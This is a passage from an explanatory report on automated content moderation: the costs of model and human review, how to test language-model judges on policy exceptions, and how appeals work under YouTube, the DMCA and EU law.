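| Limit reach | Viewers, perhaps without knowing why | It can restore the reach, but the first audience has gone |
| Redirect income | Advertising money | Completely, if it holds the money during a dispute |
| Hold before publication | Time, which matters most for news | It can publish the upload late |
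| Remove | Audience, links and sometimes a public record | Mostly, if it kept a copy and learns of the mistake |
| Close the account | Everything stored there | Only if it kept the data and agrees to reopen the account |
| Report to police | Privacy, and perhaps much more | It can't undo an investigation |

The platform compares actions by calculating the expected harm of each. Suppose a label does 0.5 units of harm to an allowed upload and prevents half the harm of a violation. Its expected harm is 0.5 whatever the probability *p* of a violation. If no reviewer is available, the label is the best choice when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.875, and the platform should remove the upload only above that. A warning label might suit war footage, but it would do little for a studio whose entire film was still available. Redirecting the upload's income to the studio would help more, though a critic who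 wins the dispute should get the money back.

Holding an upload before publication prevents the most harm from a real violation, but the check has to be fast. *CoPE* (2025) describes the choice between a quick check, which limits accuracy, and a check after posting, which limits how much harm the platform can prevent. Any delay during a hold harms the uploader, whereas under the German presumption it harms the rights holder.

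### The medical photographs

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the press calls Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video consultation, according to *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a *New York Times* report. Google's software flagged the photographs as child abuse images. They were new, so the software couldn't have found them by matching them against a database of known images.

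According to EFF, Google employees upheld the software's flag, and the company reported Mark to the authorities without telling him. Employees also looked through all his family photographs. The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics* reports that Google closed the account and that Mark lost nearly a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, along with a phone plan. Mark sent Google the police's finding that no crime had occurred, but the company refused to reopen the account, even after the *Times* asked about it. Within a day of flagging Mark, Google had also flagged a father in Houston over photographs for a doctor, and the police cleared him too.

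Missing a real case is also very harmful here, because it can leave a child in danger. US platforms have to report apparent child abuse material to a national center, so they have little freedom to set their own threshold for reporting. But Google could have reported the photographs, blocked anyone from sharing them, and still let Mark download his emails and contacts. Closing the account probably did little more to protect the child, and it greatly increased the harm of being wrong.

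Google could also have revised its decision after the police finding, which sharply reduced the probability of a violation. Closing the account might no longer have been justified, even if it had seemed so in February. A platform should recalculate whenever it receives important new evidence.

In a later case, the software may well have identified the file correctly. A developer uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained child abuse images, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. He reported the dataset to a child safety organization, which led to its removal, but he couldn't get into his Google accounts for months. Deleting the file was right whatever he knew, but closing his account needed a separate decision based on what he knew and intended.

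### Whether cost still forbids reading every case

Platforms have long argued that they receive too much material for anyone to consider each case. Language models weaken that argument because their prices are falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Answering a PhD-level science question at 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

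That rate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, so moderation costs may fall faster or slower. The decline in prices also slows once a level of performance has been available for a while, to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Other estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the method.

Checking video takes much more computation than checking text. Google's Gemini models use about 100 tokens per second of video at low resolution and 300 at high resolution, so a two-minute video takes about 12,000 tokens even at low resolution, while a short post might take 50.

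YouTube is a useful test because it receives so much video. The company counts more than 20 million uploads a day, and Digiday's *As YouTube turns 20, here are the numbers you need to know* (2025) puts the total at 500 hours of video uploaded per minute, an average of about two minutes per upload. In August 2026, Google charged outside customers $0.15 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, for requests that could wait for an answer. The prompt and verdict lengths below are assumptions.

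| Item | Tokens a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|
| All new video, at low resolution | 259 billion | $38,900 |
| A 2,000-token policy prompt for each upload | 40 billion | $6,000 |
| A 200-token verdict for each upload | 4 billion | $5,000 |
| Total | 303 billion | $49,900 |

That is about $18 million a year, or a quarter of a cent per upload. High resolution would raise the total to about $47 million, and the stronger Gemini 3.6 Flash would cost about $87 million at low resolution. A platform looking only for copyright exceptions needs to check just the matches. Checking all 2.5 billion of Content ID's claims from 2025 at a quarter of a cent each would cost about $6 million, or more if the claimed videos were longer than average.

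A model can now choose which parts of a long video to process. PPC Land (2026) reports that in Google's own tests this selection cut token use by 88 percent on two sets of long videos and by 58 percent on a set of harder questions. It would save few tokens on two-minute uploads.

Human review costs far more than model review. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well professional reviewers and six models found material that advertisers might want to avoid, such as alcohol or violence. The test used up to a minute of each of 1,500 videos. The reviewers cost $974, about 65 cents a video, while Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite cost $28, nearly all of it for processing the images.

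The reviewers were also more accurate. Only 2 percent of the videos they flagged were acceptable, compared with 13 percent for Flash-Lite. All six models wrongly flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as being about drugs, alcohol or tobacco. The researchers work for Zefr, a brand safety company. They scored the reviewers by having a senior colleague check a sample of their work, which may have overstated the reviewers' accuracy. The models are also several generations old.

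Having people watch up to a minute of each YouTube upload would cost about $4.7 billion a year, at 65 cents a video. So a large platform can afford to have a model read every case, but it can't afford to have a person do the same. That makes it more important to choose carefully which cases people see.

Speed and cost also limit which models a platform can use. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, found that the strongest models it tested may be too slow and expensive for real-time use, and that mid-sized models can handle most routine cases. TikTok first runs a cheap filter that compares each new video with a bank of high-risk examples, and a larger model checks only the videos that the filter passes on. According to Wang and colleagues, the filter drops 97.5 percent of videos and cuts computing costs to 1.5 percent of the cost of checking every video with the larger model. However, the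 larger model can't catch violations in the videos that the filter drops.

A platform can also use the 65 cents to check whether the costs in the formula are sensible. If a review costs 0.3 units and 65 cents, a missed violation costs about $2.20 and a wrongful removal about $8.70. A critic who loses a week of income to a wrongful removal would consider $8.70 far too low. If the platform instead set the two costs at $25 and $100, a perfect reviewer would be worth consulting whenever *p* was between about 0.03 and 0.99.

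### Whether reviewers correct the machine or defer to it

Reviewers may accept the machine's verdict without checking it, which is called automation bias. Suppose they copy the verdict half the time and are otherwise always right. With a review cost of 0.3, the range worth referring shrinks from 0.3–0.925 to 0.6–0.85. If they copied it more than about 63 percent of the time, no case would be worth referring.

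Mark's case is consistent with deference, since Google's employees upheld a verdict that the police quickly rejected. But the employees may not have had the nurse's request, and a careful reviewer without it could have made the same mistake. In an example from EFF, by contrast, reviewers didn't accept all of the software's matches. LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 over files that its software had matched with known child abuse images, but manual review confirmed only 31 of them. LinkedIn had already made the reports by then.

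Neither example can show how often reviewers defer. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research finding that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and that combining people with AI introduces new biases. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) describes an experiment modeled on Community Notes, where users add context to misleading posts. The researchers gave participants supportive, neutral or argumentative feedback on their notes and randomly labeled it as coming from an AI or a human expert. They concluded that AI feedback could improve the notes by getting people to engage with counterarguments. This gives some reason to show reviewers the best case against the machine's verdict, though revising a note is a different task from ruling on someone else's post.

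When reviewers usually agree with the machine, they may be deferring to it, or the machine may be right. To find out, a platform can send the same cases to two groups of reviewers and show the verdict to only one. If the group that can't see it corrects 80 percent of the machine's errors and the other group corrects 50 percent, showing the verdict is causing reviewers to miss errors. The platform could then have reviewers record their own decision before they see the verdict, or show them only the facts the model found, such as the length of the clip and the passage where the critic discusses it.

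## Writing the policy and testing the model before it acts

An operator has to test a language-model judge to learn how many exceptions it recognizes and how many violations it wrongly exempts. The operator first writes the exception, then builds test cases and measures the judge on them. Next, the operator runs the judge beside the live system without letting its decisions take effect. The operator tests the judge again whenever the model changes.

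### Writing the exception

*CoPE* describes a small moderation model trained on policies with a fixed format: a definition of the harm, a list of what violates the rule, a list of exceptions, and some borderline examples. Its developers left out any criterion that would require guessing an author's intentions. For the film review, an operator could replace "clips used for criticism" with something visible, such as "clips that the speaker or caption discusses".

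The developers also found a way to detect unclear wording without reading every item. They had a language model rewrite each policy in different words with the same meaning, labeled the same content under both versions, and read only the items whose labels differed. They then revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed closely. This method can't reveal a mistake that both versions produce.

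Exceptions are especially sensitive to wording. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote 12 criteria for conversations in which a helper supports a client, each in four grammatical forms and in both English and Korean. They sent 51,744 requests to six low-cost models and one stronger one. For each form, the table gives an example based on the film review and the average agreement (kappa) between low-cost models from different companies on short constructed cases.

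| Form | Example | Agreement, English criteria | Agreement, Korean criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | The critic discusses the clip | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Negated | The critic does not leave the clip undiscussed | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Conditional | If the critic does not discuss the clip, block the video | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Exception | Block the video. This does not apply if the critic discusses the clip | 0.73 | 0.60 |

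The first two forms mean the same thing, and so do the last two. Overall, the odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times as high for the negated, conditional and exception forms as for the affirmative form.

The low-cost models also gave different verdicts on equivalent wordings of the same case, on average in 11 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the language and the forms. When two verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong, so a rate of 12 percent means that at least 6 percent of all the verdicts were wrong. The stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict in no more than 3.5 percent of the constructed cases.

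Some of these errors would be hard to catch by reading the model's explanation. One Korean criterion required that a counselor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized, but still ruled this a violation.

Han and Kim used no human labels, so they measured consistency, not accuracy. Claude wrote all the test materials, which may have favored the Claude models. The study also used support conversations, which differ from moderation. But a contextual exception usually takes one of the three forms that caused trouble, so an operator should at least try an affirmative wording. For example, the judge could answer "Does the critic discuss the clip?" and ordinary code could then apply the exception. The operator would have to test that version too, because splitting hate speech definitions into questions often made results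 worse.

Policy writers should also specify whether indirect signs count toward the exception. In 36 of the constructed cases, the client only hinted at the fact that created the exception. Depending on the model, 43 to 92 percent of verdicts in these cases followed the literal wording. A critic who mocks a scene without mentioning it could face the same problem.

### One rule among many

A language-model judge may apply a rule differently when its prompt also contains the other rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 exchanges between users and chatbots, using 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification for its own models. Each model applied every rule separately and then all 57 together.

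In one exchange, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given the full rulebook.

Depending on the model, between 65 and 79 percent of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, nearly always toward leniency. The verdict on a whole rulebook conflicted with the separate verdicts roughly 10 to 30 percent of the time with two rules, and 40 to 80 percent of the time with all 57.

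Part of that increase would occur even without leniency. If a model wrongly found a violation in 1 percent of separate checks, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm about 44 percent of the time. The shifts on individual rules don't have this problem, but they don't show which verdict was right, because nobody had established the correct answers. A model that sees "Be warm" by itself may be too strict.

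For a platform, leniency could mean more missed violations, fewer wrongful removals, or both. It helps to test the exact prompt the judge will use, because results for one rule may not carry over to the full policy. Spelling out how the rules interact also helps. Liao and colleagues had software revise the rulebook, and the two best revisions added explicit priorities and exemptions. These revisions removed the conflict in 18 and 21 percent of new exchanges and introduced one in only 4 percent.

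### Following a policy that departs from training

A platform may want to allow posts that a model learned to remove, or remove posts that it learned to allow. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked two small, older models to classify posts, first without a policy and then with a looser or stricter one, and counted how often the answer changed. Under a hate speech policy that removed only explicit dehumanization, Llama 3.1 8B reversed 51 percent of its earlier removals and Mistral 7B reversed 73 percent.

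Barreto and colleagues treat the unchanged answers as resistance, which probably overstates the problem. They seem to have counted every post the model had removed, including posts that the looser policy would also remove. Similarly, under a stricter policy, a fine-tuned version of Llama changed only 21 percent of its verdicts on 127 posts it had previously allowed. But the breakdown implies that 99 of those posts were neither hateful nor offensive, so most of them should have stayed up anyway. The model changed its verdict on about 22 of the 28 hateful or offensive posts.

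A fairer test uses only cases where the new policy requires a different answer. An operator could write one policy that allows clips the critic discusses and another that allows no clips at all. A judge that keeps the film review up under both is not applying the policy. *CoPE* uses the same idea in training, giving its model identical content with opposite labels under opposite policies. The model scored an F1 of 0.91 on the paper's own hate speech test, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o, but only 0.73 on harassment.

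Detailed policies change what newer models flag. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, adding detailed rules and exceptions to bare category definitions roughly halved the share of random Bluesky posts that models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25 percent. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 found 67 percent of the unsafe posts, and 55 percent of the posts it flagged were unsafe.

When the researchers asked models to cite the rules behind their decisions on 1,000 posts, however, Gemma 4 never cited half of the 177 rules. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied to any of the posts. An operator can't tell whether a judge will apply an exception unless the test includes cases that need it.

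### Building test cases in pairs

The most informative test cases come in pairs that differ only in the fact that creates the exception, such as a film review containing a clip and the same clip without commentary. If the judge allows the review and blocks the clip alone, its decision probably depends on the commentary. If it allows both, its correct answer on the review is little evidence that it can recognize the exception.

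A good set also includes changes that should make no difference.

| Change to the film review | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Leave up |
| Replace the commentary with silence | Block |
| Replace the commentary with talk about the critic's holiday | Block |
| Give the critic a different accent | Leave up |
| Remove the word "review" from the title | Leave up |

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) audits four language models using 2,046 pairs of HateCheck texts. The correct label changes in 600 pairs and stays the same in 1,446.

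Pairs can also come from real material. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, used pairs of comments from the same Reddit discussion, one of which broke a community rule. A program that always answers "no rules broken" gets half of the comments right, but it scores zero if a pair counts only when both answers are correct. Real pairs are more natural than constructed ones, but the two comments differ in many ways, so it is harder to tell which fact the model used.

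The operator should store every annotator's answer, because the majority label alone doesn't show how many annotators disagreed. If three of five would allow a post and two would remove it, 40 percent disagree with the label. The Bluesky researchers agreed well on whether posts were safe (kappa of 0.81), but two of them agreed much less on which model had made the better decision when the models disagreed (kappa of 0.27). An operator can score the judge on the cases where annotators agree and send the divided ones back to the policy's author, since some of the disagreement will come from unclear wording.

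The operator should also report results separately for each exception, community and language. Melis and colleagues found that Llama 3, an older model, misjudged 94 percent of the HateCheck texts that quote hate to condemn it but only 6 percent of the harmless texts with profanity. An average would have hidden that gap, as well as Chance and Chang's finding that models did worst on slurs reclaimed in Black communities. The operator should test both the posts and the policy in different languages, because the low-cost models Han and Kim tested changed 11 to 16 percent of their verdicts when only the language of the criterion changed.

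These breakdowns leave few cases in each category. According to *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), HateCheck has only 106 allowed texts about immigrants and 106 about trans people, spread over several kinds of exception. Many of these texts are the same sentence with a different group's name, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated texts.

### How many cases are enough

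If exceptions cover 2 percent of matches, a random sample of 1,000 matches contains about 20 of them. A judge that recognizes 16 of them has a measured rate of 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 percent. With 400 excepted cases and the same measured rate, the range narrows to about 76 to 84 percent.

That difference can determine whether the judge is worth using. Assume again that a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation, and that the judge wrongly exempts 5 percent of violations. In 1,000 matches, it lets through 49 of the 980 violations, which adds 49 units of harm. If it recognizes a share *r* of the 20 exceptions, it prevents 20 × 4 × *r*, or 80*r*, units of harm. The judge is therefore worth using only if *r* is above 49/80, or about 61 percent. Of the two samples, only the one with 400 exceptions is large enough to rule out a lower rate.

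The 5 percent figure is also an estimate. If the judge exempts 49 of 980 violations in a test, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3.8 and 6.5 percent. At 6.5 percent, the judge would have to recognize about 80 percent of exceptions to be worth using. Violations are plentiful, so the operator can easily test more of them.

Exceptions are harder to collect because finding 400 at random would mean reading about 20,000 matches. The operator can instead search successful disputes, uploads with words such as "review" in the title, and channels known for criticism or parody. But a test built only from uploads labeled as reviews will be too easy, and one built only from disputes will leave out uploads by people who never complain. Using several sources is better, but the operator still needs a random sample to estimate the base rate.

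### Being right every time

A language-model judge can do well on a single run and still decide a similar upload differently. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be correct across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

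The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so these figures aren't error rates for moderation, but the method carries over well. An operator can run each test case four times, then rerun it with the picture cropped, the caption reworded or the commentary moved, and count the case as passed only if every verdict is correct. Setting the temperature to zero won't make the judge treat two similar reviews alike.

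Inconsistency also helps people evade enforcement. If a judge wrongly exempts a pirated clip 5 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who uploads it ten times has about a 40 percent chance of getting it through at least once. The platform can reduce this risk by reusing the first verdict for identical files.

Images need extra tests. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and more reasoning helped much less with images than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks. The most common causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21 percent) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20 percent). In a medical photograph, the decisive cue might be a ruler beside a rash.

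A second model may not catch these mistakes. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80 percent of those models failed for the same reason. An operator who wants two models to confirm each other should first check how often both are wrong on the same case.

### Running silently beside the live system

In a silent run, the judge receives real uploads and records its verdicts, but the existing system still makes the decisions. This can expose problems that a test on stored uploads can't, such as captions that arrive after the judge has ruled, a sudden change in what people post, or delays at busy times. The Bluesky comparison used saved posts, and its researchers note that they didn't test the models on a live stream.

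Suppose the live system blocks all of the next 10,000 matches, and 200 of them fall under an exception. A judge with the same error rates as before would correctly exempt 160 of those 200 and wrongly exempt 490 violations. Reviewers can read all 650 and find that only about 25 percent deserved the exemption.

The 40 exceptions that the judge missed are much harder to find, because they are among 9,350 uploads that both systems would block. A random sample of 500 would contain about two. So a silent run can measure wrongful exemptions fairly quickly, but the operator still needs the collected test cases to measure how often the judge recognizes exceptions. Disputes may reveal some of the missed exceptions later.

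The Bluesky researchers looked for missed violations among unlabeled posts that closely resembled posts Bluesky had labeled. They judged 35 percent of these posts unsafe, compared with 2.7 percent of random posts. An operator could similarly look for missed exceptions among blocked uploads that resemble known reviews and parodies.

A silent run also shows whether the judge's confidence can guide human review. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice and a confidence score instead of written text. Jev was at least 80 percent confident about 72 percent of the Bluesky posts and got 94 percent of those right, compared with 87 percent overall. On one set of Reddit comments, it was that confident about 41 percent of the comments and got only 68 percent of those right. Laya was slightly less accurate on the Bluesky posts it was confident about than on the whole set.

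Running the model without acting on its decisions can't show how people will respond once those decisions take effect. Uploaders may learn to add a sentence of commentary to a pirated film, so the operator should start by applying the decisions to a small share of uploads and keep checking samples.

### Testing again after a change

A new model can behave differently from the one it replaces, even if both come from the same provider. Han and Kim found that models from the same provider agreed with one another about as often as models from different providers. An upgrade therefore needs the same tests as a switch to another provider's model.

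A change to the prompt that improves one model may not improve another. Liao and colleagues found that, compared with a simple prompt, requiring a verdict on every rule made three models more consistent and two less consistent. When Mazzoni and Failla added five similar past decisions to the full list of rules for large Reddit communities, Jev's accuracy rose by 12 percentage points and Laya's fell by about one.

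The model also needs retesting when the policy changes. *Case as Judge* (2026) introduces a test set of 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which got new labels when the policy changed. The other 40,000 are useful too, because a new exception shouldn't change the verdict on posts it doesn't cover.

The operator should run the old and new judges on the same cases and compare their decisions case by case. Suppose the old judge recognizes 320 of 400 exceptions and the new one recognizes 328. The new judge might have fixed 28 mistakes and made 20 new ones. The gain of 8 could easily be chance, but the 20 new mistakes are worth reading. If 15 of them are parodies, the operator can keep using the old judge for parodies, or send parodies to human reviewers, until the new judge improves.

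## Designing notices and appeals

Once a system is live, the operator learns about many of its mistakes from appeals. Suppose a platform takes a million actions and 5 percent of them are wrong. Suppose also that people appeal 5 percent of the wrong actions and 0.5 percent of the correct ones, and that reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Wrong actions | Correct actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
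| Taken | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appealed | 2,500 | 4,750 | 7,250 |
| Reversed | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Left standing | 47,500 | 950,000 | 997,500 |

The true wrongful share is 5 percent, but neither the platform nor a critic could work that out from the appeals. The overturn rate is 2,500 out of 7,250, or 34 percent, which a critic might take as the platform's error rate. The platform might reply that it had to reverse only 0.25 percent of its actions.

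If *w* is the wrongful share of actions, and wronged people are *k* times as likely to appeal as everyone else, the overturn rate is

*kw* / (*kw* + 1 − *w*).

In the example, *k* is 10. If 20 percent of the actions were wrong and *k* were only 2, the overturn rate would be 33 percent, almost the same as in the example, even though the system would be making four times as many mistakes. Better reviewers also wouldn't help the other 47,500 people, who never appealed.

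### Disputing a claim on YouTube

Suppose Content ID has blocked the film review. Under YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*, the studio has 30 days to respond to a dispute. The studio can release the claim, reinstate it, file a formal removal request, or let the claim expire. If the studio reinstates the claim, the critic can appeal, and the studio then has seven days to answer.

The second deadline was also 30 days until 2022. Tubefilter's *YouTube cuts Content ID appeal period from 30 days to seven* reports that YouTube then shortened it to seven and let people with blocked videos skip the dispute and appeal directly. The longest the critic might wait for the studio's answers therefore fell from 60 days to 37, or to 7 if the critic skipped the dispute.

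The studio can reject the appeal and request removal. If that request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and gives the channel a copyright strike, according to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*. The critic can still file a DMCA counter-notice, which brings the video back unless the studio goes to court. Claimants rarely do, according to *Removing a Copyright Claim on YouTube*, a guide by the music website Free To Use, but the guide gives no figures. A critic who is right and persists will probably win, but the process could take about seven weeks and involve a strike and the risk of a lawsuit.

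YouTube handles disputes over money better than disputes over blocked videos. When both sides want to run advertisements, it holds the income until the dispute is resolved. According to YouTube's *Monetization during Content ID disputes*, if the uploader disputes within five days of the claim, YouTube holds everything the video has earned since the claim began. If the uploader disputes later, YouTube holds only what the video earns from the date of the dispute, which could be very little for a review of a new film. If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader has five days to appeal before YouTube releases the held money to the claimant.

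YouTube blocks any Short between one and three minutes long that has an active claim, even if the rights holder chose only to track the video. A two-minute review therefore loses its audience during a dispute, while a longer review might have stayed online.

A video can also lose its value before the DMCA's waiting period ends. In an October 2008 letter cited by the legal scholar Seltzer, John McCain's presidential campaign wrote to YouTube about takedowns of its videos and asked for a full legal review of every notice against a candidate's account. Under the 10-to-14-business-day rule, a video could have stayed offline until October 31, four days before the election, even if the campaign had filed a counter-notice on the date of the letter.

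### Appeals under EU law

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform to send a statement of reasons when it restricts someone's content or account. The statement must give the facts and the rule behind the decision, disclose any use of automation, and explain how the user can challenge the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't rely on software alone. Under Article 21, users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

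Article 17(9) of the 2019 copyright directive adds further requirements for copyright. Large sharing platforms must offer a quick complaint procedure with human review, rights holders must justify their removal requests, and member states must provide out-of-court settlement. But the directive doesn't specify who should employ the human reviewer. If one of the studio's own employees rechecked its claim, the review would be human but not independent. Germany's law requires the reviewer to be impartial.

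| Procedure | Who decides | Time limit | Who bears the delay | What losing can cost the uploader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content ID dispute | The claimant | 30 days | The uploader, if the video is blocked | Removal and a strike |
| Content ID appeal | The claimant | 7 days | The uploader, if the video is blocked | Removal and a strike |
| DMCA counter-notice | A court, if the sender sues | 10 to 14 business days | The uploader | A lawsuit |
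| DSA internal complaint | The platform, with staff supervision | No fixed number of days | The uploader | Usually nothing more |
| DSA outside body | An independent body | 90 days, or up to 180 for complex cases | The uploader | Usually nothing more |
| Article 17(9) complaint | A human reviewer | "Without undue delay" | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |

The DSA procedures also cover people who report a post to get it removed. In those cases, the delay harms the person who reported it, who may be the target of the abuse.

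### What the outside bodies have found

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures. The Centre, based in Dublin, hears disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. It doesn't accept copyright cases, so it couldn't help the film critic. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* notes that the Centre started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded.

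Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible. It made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User won because the platform didn't send the content | 7,378 | 71.7% |
| User won after the Centre reviewed the content | 1,714 | 16.7% |
| Platform won after the Centre reviewed the content | 1,193 | 11.6% |

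Users won 88 percent of all decisions, but 81 percent of those wins were defaults. When the Centre could see the content, it overturned 59 percent of the platforms' decisions. Defaults made up about two-thirds of users' wins in the Centre's first report, according to RTÉ. The Centre began accepting disputes about account suspensions in June 2025, which probably explains much of the increase. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes about Facebook and Instagram.

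The Centre overturned 52 percent of the removals it reviewed and 63 percent of the decisions to leave content up. For hate speech, it reversed 35 of 77 removals and 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave a post up. These figures are not overall error rates, because people chose which decisions to dispute, and campaign groups submitted many of the hate speech cases.

A user may also win an appeal and find that the platform doesn't carry out the decision. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from three civil society groups, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Meta did restore an artistic nude in March 2026, after a Czech photographer disputed its removal from Facebook in December 2025 and the Centre found that blurring had brought the image within Meta's rules.

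Results from User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, suggest that cooperation depends heavily on the platform. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok's final handling of content matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90 percent of cases, compared with about 13 percent for Meta. The researchers work for User Rights and for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so they have a stake in the system.

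User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings, but missing information accounts for many of those findings too. More encouragingly, platforms reversed themselves early in 35.8 percent of its completed cases. User Rights sends the platform the user's explanation at the start and invites it to reconsider. A platform could do the same in its own appeals with little extra work, because an explanation may supply the missing context.

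### Why people do not appeal

Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, asked 1,212 US internet users to imagine receiving a legal notice about something they had posted. If they believed the notice was mistaken, 34 percent would challenge it, 36 percent would not, and 30 percent didn't know. The last two groups gave these reasons, often more than one:

| Reason for not challenging the notice | Share |
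|---|---|
| Cost | 81% |
| Time | 66% |
| Wanting to avoid trouble | 53% |
| Not knowing how to challenge it | 34% |
| Not understanding the legal issue | 28% |

In practice, counter-notices often amount to less than 1 percent of removals. This isn't directly comparable with the 34 percent who said in a survey that they would fight a notice, because most people whose material is removed may know that it infringed. Still, the survey figure probably overstates how many would do so, since saying so is easier than signing a legal statement.

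Better notices could address the last two reasons. *Copyright's Chilling Tale of Content Moderation* (Fiesler and Zacher, 2021) analyzed a survey of 2,376 people in fan communities, where remixes and other borrowings are common. About 75 percent were unfamiliar with the DMCA, and many creators didn't know they could appeal. Others knew but thought appealing was pointless, or didn't want to reveal their real names. The survey reached people through a fan advocacy organization, so they may have been unusually interested in copyright, which makes their unfamiliarity with the DMCA more striking.

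Creators who depend on one platform also worry about what happens if they lose a dispute. EFF describes a music reviewer who accepts every Content ID claim because fighting could take months, and so loses most or all of the direct income from the videos. Creators who get enough copyright strikes can lose their whole channel. In *We Learn Through Mistakes*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023) found that most of the European creators they interviewed censored or adjusted their work before posting it, partly because they felt unable to use the appeal process.

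Supporters of rights holders explain the scarcity of appeals differently. IPWatchdog (2016) argues that the Google Search data used by Urban and colleagues lacks counter-notices because a search engine has no uploader to alert. This is a fair objection to using search data to judge counter-notices, but it doesn't explain why people who do receive notices hesitate to appeal.

Receiving a notice also seems to affect how much people post later. Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online*, followed 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received takedown notices from copyright enforcement software. On average, the accounts posted less afterward, and their daily number of public tweets, which had been rising, began to fall. Some of the lost tweets may have been infringing, so the result doesn't measure how much lawful speech was lost. The wording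 of a notice may reduce the effect. Penney (2019), in *Privacy and Legal Automation*, found that telling people about their legal rights can make notices less intimidating.

### Rewarding justified complaints

Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, tested whether people would complain more if they were paid for winning. They had 148 students in the Netherlands play a game in pairs. One student acted as the platform and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution. The other acted as the creator and had 30 seconds to study the same maze. The platform's decision about the maze represented a decision about whether to take something down.

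The incentives resembled those of takedown law. A wrongful takedown cost the creator 4 tokens and the platform nothing. Each time the platform wrongly left content up, its risk of losing all its earnings from that set of five rounds rose by 10 percentage points. The creator could pay 2 tokens to object, but the objection had only a 25 percent chance of reaching the platform, which could still uphold its decision.

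Some of the pairs then played with an outside dispute body. If an objection failed, the creator could pay 5 tokens to take the case there. A creator who won got 8 tokens from the platform and recovered the 4 lost in the takedown.

| | Without the dispute body | With the dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Takedowns that creators challenged | 12% | 44% |
| Platform's first decisions that were correct, easy mazes | 61% | 74% |
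| Platform's first decisions that were correct, hard mazes | 56% | 55% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Platform's average earnings per round, in tokens | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Creator's average earnings per round, in tokens | 7.24 | 8.19 |

Without the dispute body, creators increasingly gave up on challenging takedowns, disputing 20 percent in the first half of the session and 12 percent in the second. With it, they took 90 of 97 eligible cases to the body and won 58. The risk of losing a dispute made platforms more accurate on easy mazes but not on hard ones. If hard mazes are like parodies and easy ones like full-length films, penalties alone won't make platforms better at recognizing parody. Most of the improvement came from the dispute body correcting mistakes.

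The experiment assumed that the body never made mistakes. It also had no rights holders, and half the mazes called for a takedown, whereas most real matches are probably valid. The exact percentages therefore don't predict what would happen on YouTube. The experiment is better evidence for the general finding that people complain more when they have a realistic chance of winning and get their costs back.

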